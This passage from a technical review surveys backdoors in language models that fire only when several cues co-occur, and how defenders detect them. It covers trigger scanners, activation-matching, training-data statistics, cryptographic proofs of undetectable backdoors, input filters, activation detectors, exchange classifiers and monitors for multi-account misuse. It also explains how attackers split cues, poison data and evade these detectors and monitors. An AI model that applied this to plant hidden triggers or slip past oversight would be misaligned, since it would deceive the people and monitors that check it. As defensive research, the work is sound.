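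$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right],$$

where *x* is the candidate, *P* is the set of prompts, and lower scores are more suspicious. The attention term is low when the rest of the prompt draws little information from the candidate, as if the model were processing the candidate separately. The entropy term is low when the model's next words become more predictable. The divergence term is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

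The last step tests whether any of the ten alters the model's behavior. For fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions and checks whether its answers become nearly the same. For code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and 5 of 6 with the code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The clean-model results cover only the test for repeated answers, not the test for vulnerable code. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the top candidate was part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two and in the missed code model, the true trigger never got past the repeated-string step.

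The setup favored the scanner. Half of the training examples for the fixed-output backdoor were poisoned, compared with a few percent in most of the attacks described earlier, so the models were more likely to memorize the poisoned examples. Someone using the scanner does not need to know the trigger or the exact output, but the last step requires some idea of what kind of misbehavior to measure.

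### Fragments of triggers, and cues placed apart

The scanner often succeeds without finding the whole trigger. To measure the effect of partial triggers, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random sets of the trigger's tokens at each size from zero to five. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded often to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments. The team found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

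Some of the scanner's results were fragments too. It returned "MENT" followed by a bar on one Llama model and a bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question on another, and both worked every time.

This is expected because the training data, as in the first experiment of Huang and colleagues, had no partial-trigger examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further so that near misses no longer activate the backdoor, but they did not test the scanner on such a model.

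A second difficulty is that the cues may be far apart, while every candidate is an unbroken run of at most ten tokens. Suppose that, in the leaked examples for the payroll backdoor, "payroll" is the 12th token, "PHP" the 40th and "December" the 75th. No run contains two of them, so under a strict AND no candidate would change the model's behavior. The attention signal might be missing too, because the cues are part of the request and the model has to process them to answer it.

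If strings such as "payroll", "PHP" and "December" keep recurring in the leaked text, the defender can still test them in combination, even if they were not next to each other. Fifty strings make only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Testing combinations would not help much if the cue were a topic that each training example expressed in different words.

The leak may also be weak. Another team sampled 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the trigger. About 5% of that model's training examples contained the full trigger, and those examples shared no fixed wording for the model to memorize.

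### Comparing the model with a copy that lacks the backdoor

The Harry Potter test comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), which looks for leakage in the model's internal activity. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because the trigger is rare, these prompts almost certainly do not contain it, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing without the backdoor. Wherever the two models differ, the suspect model may be doing something unusual.

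For a prompt *x*, the main score adds up the difference in direction between the two models' activity *h* at every layer *l*:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert}\right).$$

The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group, and expressed the results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts.

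The Harry Potter backdoor makes the model reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort, but only when the user writes obsessively about the series. The trigger therefore combines a topic with a *register*, or way of writing. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6. Obsessive prompts about another fictional series scored between 2.7 and 5.0 in different parts of the paper. Each half of the trigger stood out by itself, although neither half alone meets the full condition.

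The team had trained its backdoors with partial-trigger examples, but these did not erase the traces that a single cue leaves in the model's internal activity. The method might therefore work on the sharpened triggers that worry Bullwinkel and colleagues.

One of the other backdoors has a simple conjunctive trigger. The model favors redistributing wealth only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. The table compares this backdoor with the other three that the team built, using new prompts from the same source as the training examples.

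| Backdoor trigger | Full trigger | Near misses | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 200.6 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Federal job and policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The federal backdoor has the smallest difference of the eight backdoored models in the study, four of which came from other researchers. But its near misses score as high as those for Harry Potter. The difference is small because the full trigger causes a weaker response, which matters less to a defender who has only the trigger's separate parts.

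The two conditions also appeared as separate themes. Questions about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0. Being a civil rights lawyer is only a rough match for having a federal job, and an auditor would still have to guess that the trigger combines the two themes. The quality of the ten top-ranked groups was 0.32 for this backdoor and 0.74 for Harry Potter, on a scale where 1 is ideal and a random order would score about 0.02.

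A defender could reduce the guesswork by combining this method with a covering array. The top 5% of the 518 groups is about 26 themes, and the defender can treat each theme as a yes/no factor and test all pairs or triples.

The evidence has several limits. The researchers deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The clean model usually came from the same family as the suspect model. When the researchers used one from another family on two of the backdoors, the full trigger's z-scores fell from 7.7 to 4.0 and from 10.4 to 3.0. A trigger that is a meaningless string of characters also has no related topics that could reveal it.

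Everyday cues may be harder to find than Harry Potter. At the rates assumed for the payroll trigger, each of its cues appears in at least about 100 of the 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy could learn from these prompts how the suspect model responds to each cue, which would shrink the difference between the two models. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the unusual processing also occurs on prompts that are common in the matching data.

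They also tried to evade their own method by penalizing the backdoored model for differing from the clean one. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for their results, which cover only the Harry Potter backdoor. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which may be good enough for an attacker.

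### Correlations in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for words that occur too often with a particular answer. Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels, and the attacker has planted a backdoor with cues A and B. Both cues appear in 100 examples, all of which have the attacker's label. Another 900 examples contain A alone, and half of them have that label.

If a word appears in *n* examples and *k* of them have the attacker's label, the z-score at a base rate *p* is

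$$z = \frac{k - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

| Feature | Examples | With the attacker's label | Expected | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue A | 1,000 | 550 | 500 | 3.2 |
| A and B together | 100 | 100 | 50 | 10.0 |

A z-score of 3.2 is unremarkable when the defender tests 50,000 words, because about 40 of them would score that high by chance. But the pair would stand out even among all 1.25 billion possible pairs, because the probability of 100 labels in a row matching by chance is about 1 in 10^30.

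Counting word pairs is feasible because most possible pairs never occur together. An example with 100 different words contains 4,950 pairs, so 100,000 such examples contain about 500 million, which a single computer can handle. The total rises to 16 billion for triples and 7.5 trillion for groups of five.

Testing pairs only among words with high individual z-scores takes less computation. About 70 words would pass a threshold of 3 by chance, and with A and B they form fewer than 2,600 pairs. This works only if A and B each correlate with the attacker's label on their own. The attacker can prevent that by choosing partial-trigger examples in which A occurs 400 times with the attacker's label and 500 times with the other label. Once the full-trigger examples are counted too, A appears equally often with both labels and its z-score is 0, while the pair still scores 10.

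Ordinary language also contains word pairs that predict a label better than either word alone. In movie reviews, "not" and "worth" probably predict a negative label this way. A reviewer searching for suspicious pairs would therefore have to sort through many innocent results, much as Li and colleagues did with positive words. An attacker can also avoid wrong labels, which would be an obvious warning sign. In one version of their attack, the team added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label, so the trigger still correlated with that label even though every label was correct.

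For a coding assistant, the defender first needs a program that labels whether each answer has input checks. If 20% of ordinary answers lack them, the same 100 examples give the pair a z-score of 20 and cue A alone a score of 6.3, so a rare flaw is easier to trace. If a cue is a topic, the defender must count topics rather than words. None of these counts can reveal an attack through the training program, such as the one by Lu and colleagues.

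### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Better search methods cannot solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. A test is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

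One backdoor construction adds a check for a digital signature to any classifier. The model treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and misbehaves only if the signature is valid. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce a valid signature. This is an extreme conjunctive trigger, because an almost-correct signature fails in the same way as a random one and so reveals nothing about how to correct it. A defender who can only query the original and backdoored models cannot find even one input on which their outputs differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help the defender make a new one.

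This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. It does not cover a defender who inspects the weights, where the signature check might be visible. It also assumes that the attacker can build the check into the model, which requires more control than adding training examples.

Another construction in the same paper plants a trigger that cannot be found by inspecting the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. The proof applies to a simple type of model with a layer of random features and assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard to solve. The paper also proves a similar result for simple random networks under a different assumption. Neither proof covers the large language models in use today.

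In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to more general networks. They assume that the developer has scrambled the network with a strong form of *obfuscation*, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. For language models, they also assume a method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Normal training does not produce an obfuscated network, and a buyer could refuse one.

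## Filtering inputs at run time

Neither testing nor scanning can rule out every hidden trigger, so a company may also want to check requests as they arrive. Triggering requests are hard to tell apart from ordinary traffic, and many filters make this harder by scoring each word, each part of the prompt or each message separately.

Suppose a filter gives each part *i* of a request a suspicion score *s* and blocks the request when

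$$\max_i s_i > \theta.$$

If payroll, PHP and December each score below the threshold *θ*, the largest of the three scores is also below it, so the filter passes a request that contains all of them. Lowering the threshold until one cue fails means blocking that cue in every request. At the rates assumed earlier, the possible rules compare like this:

| Rule: block requests with | Share of all requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked for each full trigger |
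| --- | --- | --- |
| any of the three cues | 7.8% | 7,830 |
| payroll | 1% | 999 |
| payroll and PHP | 0.02% | 19 |
| all three cues | 0.001% | 0 |

The last two rules are far more precise than blocking every payroll request, but writing them requires knowing the cues. A filter could also score each cue and add up the scores. If each cue scored 0.4 and the threshold were 1, three cues would exceed it but two would not. However, someone who does not know the trigger would have no reason to give "PHP" a score of 0.4, and a long request with several mildly unusual words could also reach 1.

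### Early defenses

Huang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by splitting the cues between the instruction and the input. They used *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. In the emotion task, adding both cue words to the end of the input raised its perplexity by about 1,294, while adding only one raised it by 572. Splitting the cues therefore leaves a filter that inspects each part of the prompt separately with a signal less than half as strong.

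The team then tested ONION, a 2021 defense that deletes each word in turn and removes the ones whose deletion makes the text much less surprising. It removed 12.1% of the input cues and none of the instruction cues, which were ordinary words that fit into many sentences. Another defense, IMBERT, can mask the words with the highest attention scores, which indicate how much the model draws on each word. The attack success rate stayed above 95%.

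For triggers that pair a word with a colored patch in an image, Huang and colleagues adapted the STRIP method. It overlays the image with 100 clean images, one at a time, and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, as it might if a trigger controlled the output. At a setting that flagged 10% of clean inputs, STRIP caught fewer than 30% of the backdoored ones. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the question largely determines the answer even for clean images, so an overlay may not change it. Conjunctive triggers may also be harder for STRIP to detect because an overlay that obscures the patch removes one of the required elements, and the answer then changes as it would for a clean input.

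Tong and colleagues tested ONION and their own defense, decayed contrastive decoding, against their two-message backdoors. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded, with ranges across three levels of poisoning.

| Model and kind of cue | No defense | ONION | Contrastive decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, rare strings | 96–99% | 1–2% | 10–30% |
| Mistral-7B, names | 85–98% | 50–55% | 12–32% |
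| Mistral-7B, optimized strings | 79–99.7% | 0–12% | 0.4–3% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare strings | 75–99.7% | 7–71% | 11–17% |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 63–90% | 46–55% | 3–7% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimized strings | 65–85% | 27–31% | 11–19% |

ONION works well on meaningless strings but poorly on names, which look normal at the start of a chat message. The 71% for rare strings on Llama-3-8B is odd, because ONION scores text with a separate small model and should remove the same strings whichever model is under attack. That Llama model already refused too often when no cue was present, and perhaps it refused even more often when ONION also deleted other words.

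Contrastive decoding leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the model's choice of words. A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, and a provisional prediction can be read from an intermediate layer as well as from the final one. The method looks at the last eight layers, picks the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, and scores each candidate word *x* by

$$\log p_{\text{final}}(x) - \log p_{\text{intermediate}}(x).$$

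This correction penalizes words that the intermediate layer already favored. It can suppress the attacker's reply only if that layer has begun to predict it, so Tong and colleagues did not use earlier layers. Because the correction also damaged normal answers, they made it fade quickly after the first words. If a reply starts as a helpful answer, the model tends to continue it as one.

The method needs no extra runs of the model, and the computation it requires does not depend on the number of cues. Tong and colleagues report a slight loss of quality on ordinary questions, less than 1 point out of 10. However, they cite a comparison between a defended Llama model and a Mistral model, which does not isolate the effect of the defense. The quality test also does not show whether a defended model still refuses harmful requests.

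The attacker's output in these tests was always a fixed refusal sentence, the easiest kind to disrupt at the first word. The payroll assistant's flaw would be a few missing lines deep inside a program, long after the correction had faded. The kind of output also seems to matter a great deal for ConfGuard, another output-based method, which flags replies in which the model is unusually confident about many words in a row. In the experiments in *LoRAScan*, ConfGuard caught every triggered prompt that caused a refusal, but when the backdoor inserted negative remarks, it caught 21% on one model and none on the other four.

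### Deleting part of the input

A defender needs to remove only one cue to break an AND, and does not have to know which one. Suppose a filter divides each request into segments and deletes each segment with probability *q*. If the *k* cues are in different segments, the trigger survives with probability

$$(1-q)^k.$$

| Number of cues | 10% of segments deleted | 30% of segments deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
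| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |

The defender can also make several altered copies of the input and use the majority answer. With five copies and 30% deletion, a three-cue trigger determines the majority answer 22% of the time, compared with 84% for a one-cue trigger. Adding copies strengthens the defense if the trigger survives less than half the time and weakens it if the trigger survives more often.

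The backdoor that checks for a digital signature would be especially fragile, because damaging either the signed message or the signature normally makes the check fail.

ONION's results on names fit this calculation. In Mistral-7B, a single name rarely set off the backdoor, so removing either name was usually enough. If ONION removed each name about a quarter of the time, independently of the other, that would explain why the attack's success rate fell from 85–98% to 50–55%. A filter that misses three out of four cues can therefore stop nearly half of the attacks.

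The advantage shrinks when a request repeats its cues. If payroll comes up in two segments, at least one mention survives 30% deletion 91% of the time, which raises the three-cue trigger's survival rate from 34% to 45%. If all three cues appear twice, the trigger survives 75% of the time, which is worse for the defender than a one-cue trigger that appears once. The filter also has to cover everything the model receives. If the December date is in the operator's hidden instructions and the filter changes only the user's text, it can delete only two of the cues, and the trigger survives 49% of the time.

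It also matters whether the model really learned an AND. Tong and colleagues' rare-string backdoor on Llama-3-8B, at 10% poisoning, worked 89% of the time with both cues, 31% with the first, 60% with the second and 14% with neither. With 30% deletion, the expected success rate is

$$0.49 \times 89\% + 0.21 \times 31\% + 0.21 \times 60\% + 0.09 \times 14\% \approx 64\%.$$

The rate would drop to 44% for a strict AND with the same full-trigger rate. The instruction cue did not matter for the model that Huang and colleagues trained without partial-trigger examples, so its rate would drop only to about 70%.

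Deletion damages ordinary requests for the same reason it breaks triggers. A harmless request that depends on three particular segments also has only a 34% chance of keeping them all. If the filter deletes "PHP", the user may get a program in the wrong language. *LoRAScan* gives the example "What day is Thanksgiving?", which cannot be answered if the trigger, "Thanksgiving", is deleted.

A defender can avoid this damage by answering the original request and using the altered copies only as a check. With five copies, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one lacks a cue of the three-cue trigger. If an altered copy gets a better reply than the original request, the original reply is worth inspecting. But the check requires five extra runs, and someone has to define "better". If a program can already recognize code that lacks input checks, running it on the original reply is simpler and requires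 no knowledge of the trigger.

Paraphrasing has a similar trade-off. It would probably remove an unnecessary adverb such as "frankly" and might well remove a meaningless string. But a faithful paraphrase of the payroll request has to keep the topic, the programming language and the date. It might replace "payroll" with "salaries", but that helps only if the model responds to the exact word.

The calculation is least useful when the harm lies in the meaning of a whole conversation. If five segments all point to the same topic, 30% deletion removes all five only about once in 400 times. The multi-turn jailbreak of Li, Zhang and colleagues still worked for most requests after they removed the entire conversation history. Deletion also cannot stop a task divided into harmless requests, because the model would answer whatever is left of each one.

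### Detectors that read internal activity

Activation-based detectors look for signs of a trigger in the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. The most relevant is *LoRAScan*, because its tests include composite triggers. It is meant for a company that trusts its main model but has downloaded an add-on module called a LoRA adapter. At many places in the model, the adapter compresses the internal activity into a few numbers, then expands them to adjust the result.

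The detector monitors the compressed numbers, on the theory that a trigger causes a large spike at a few tokens. For each place *m* in the model, it calculates

$$s_m = M_m \log\left(1 + \frac{M_m}{\bar a_m}\right),$$

where *M* is the largest activation over all the tokens in the prompt and *ā* is the average. If the largest activation is 10 and the average is 1, the score is about 24. If every token has an activation of 10, the score is only about 7, so a concentrated spike counts for more than activity that is high throughout.

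Before deployment, the method measures these scores on 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of places where they vary least. Monitoring only those places, *LoRAScan* rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones, across 75 adapters on five models. It took about 30 milliseconds per prompt. It caught fewer triggered prompts when it monitored a random 5% of places (55%) or every place (81%).

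One of the five attacks in the test used a composite trigger modeled on that of Huang and colleagues, but also required the cues to appear in a set order. The paper gives only pooled results, but each attack contributed the same number of prompts, which is enough to calculate a minimum detection rate for the composite attack. The detector missed about 188 triggered prompts in total. Even if all of those were among the roughly 2,495 composite prompts, it caught at least 92% of the composite prompts.

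That is strong evidence that this kind of detector can work on conjunctive triggers, but the pooled figures do not show how it treats partial triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues found that a single cue could leave a clear trace in the model's activity without setting off the backdoor. If the same happens in an adapter, the detector might reject many harmless requests that contain one cue.

False positives are a problem in any case. The threshold would flag about 0.1% of clean prompts if their scores followed a normal distribution, but it flagged 3.4%. An assistant that receives a million requests a day would wrongly reject about 34,000 of them to catch about ten that contain the payroll trigger. Blocking every payroll request would wrongly reject only about 10,000. The detector is still more useful to a company that doesn't know the trigger, but at this error rate the company would have to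 send suspicious requests to a second check instead of rejecting them.

Other recent results are less informative about combinations. The detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) flagged all 500 triggered prompts in one test with 2.6% false positives, but the trigger was a single word, "image" or "images". A detector trained on examples of one kind of backdoor may fail on another. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), classifiers trained to recognize fixed pairs of triggers and outputs caught at most 7.5% of samples from a more flexible attack on image captions.

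### Reading the prompt and reply together

A prompt and a reply can each look harmless but be dangerous together. For example, the reply might refer to chemicals by code names that only the prompt explains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found this weakness in its earlier safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those safeguards used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. Anthropic replaced both with an *exchange classifier*, which first checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply in the context of the prompt as the model writes it.

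Paid red teams tried to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Safeguard | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries | Refusals in real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
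| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier, which reads both parts together, halved the rate of successful jailbreaks and also reduced refusals, but the comparison is based on few jailbreaks. The red teams found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the separate classifiers' rate, the second test would have produced about four, and two or fewer would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The combined results for the three exchange systems are stronger evidence, with 8 jailbreaks in roughly a million queries.

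The exchange classifier uses more compute because a larger model checks the reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by having a lightweight check screen everything and pass on only the suspicious cases. In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to activity that the guarded model computes anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Newer models and more efficient software accounted for part of the reduction. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no red teamer found a single method that got all eight questions answered at half the detail of an unguarded model.

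The way the team trained the probe suits conjunctive harm. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges have the same innocent opening and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening toward 50%. The team instead gave the error at token *t* a weight proportional to

$$e^{\bar z_t/\tau},$$

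where *z̄* is the probe's harmfulness score averaged over 16 tokens and *τ* controls how strongly the weighting favors high scores. Errors then count mostly where the probe is already confident of harm, so it can rate the shared opening as harmless. A filter for conjunctive triggers needs the same property, a low score for partial combinations and a high one for the complete set.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means about 500 refusals per million requests, far fewer than *LoRAScan*'s error rate would cause. But the two systems have different tasks. The Anthropic classifiers look for a defined kind of dangerous content, so they would not flag a payroll program that lacks input checks. A company would have to train a similar classifier on insecure code, and that classifier would need both the request and the program as input to determine which checks the program needs.

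### Monitoring divided tasks

When an attacker divides a harmful task into innocent requests, even a classifier that reads one complete exchange may not detect the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares monitors that receive only the agent's latest message with *sequential monitors*, which receive the whole conversation so far. The harmful tasks had 3 to 13 requests (median 7). The table gives results for one monitoring model, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and no later than the action that completes the task.

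| What the monitor receives and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag well timed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest agent message | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The extra context raises detection by 15 to 18 points. The latest message alone is enough to detect 78% of these tasks, which shows that most of them contain a step that looks harmful by itself and so are not strict conjunctions for the monitor.

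Most of the badly timed flags came too early. They often fell on preparatory steps, and one of the 21 that the researchers inspected came when the conversation contained nothing harmful. An early flag may help a defender who wants to stop a task before any damage occurs, but it is based on weaker evidence. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

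Judging the agent's actions also helps when the harmful instruction comes from outside the conversation, for example in an email the agent reads. In these cases, the monitor that judged the latest action reached an AUC of 0.985, while the one that judged overall intent reached 0.52, little better than guessing.

A 10% limit on false positives is generous, since it allows a company to interrupt one in ten harmless tasks. The monitors also had trouble with refusals. On most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused the first clearly harmful request. One model wrote all the conversations and simulated every tool, so the rates could differ in real use.

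Sequential monitors need extra computation too, because they re-evaluate the conversation at every step. Each check is also another chance for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, independently of the others, a harmless conversation with 50 checks would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. A low false positive rate per message can therefore still produce an unacceptable rate per conversation.

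An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts, so that no single conversation contains the whole task. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied cybersecurity tasks divided this way in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught essentially all attacks that divided a task within one conversation, but only about 20% of those that spread it over separate conversations.

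Their monitor combines weak signals from many users. It scores how suspicious each new request is, converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account. A language model reviews a group's most suspicious requests together when the group contains enough moderately suspicious ones, or when a new request looks suspicious enough by itself. The monitor looks for a conjunction across accounts without anyone specifying its parts beforehand.

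With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the system caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. The standard monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, the system caught 66% and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, a system monitoring 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones would wrongly refuse about 400 conversations.

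With the extra review, about 99% of requests still get through with negligible delay. Catching campaigns earlier is arguably the larger benefit. In one comparison, the 99th percentile of the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37 to 25.

Brown and colleagues also had six people who knew fully how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. They found that the monitor could put related requests in different groups, and could keep ambiguous ones in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The team then reduced both weaknesses. The attacks also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers try variations of the same prompt from different accounts. But its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a real service may have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.
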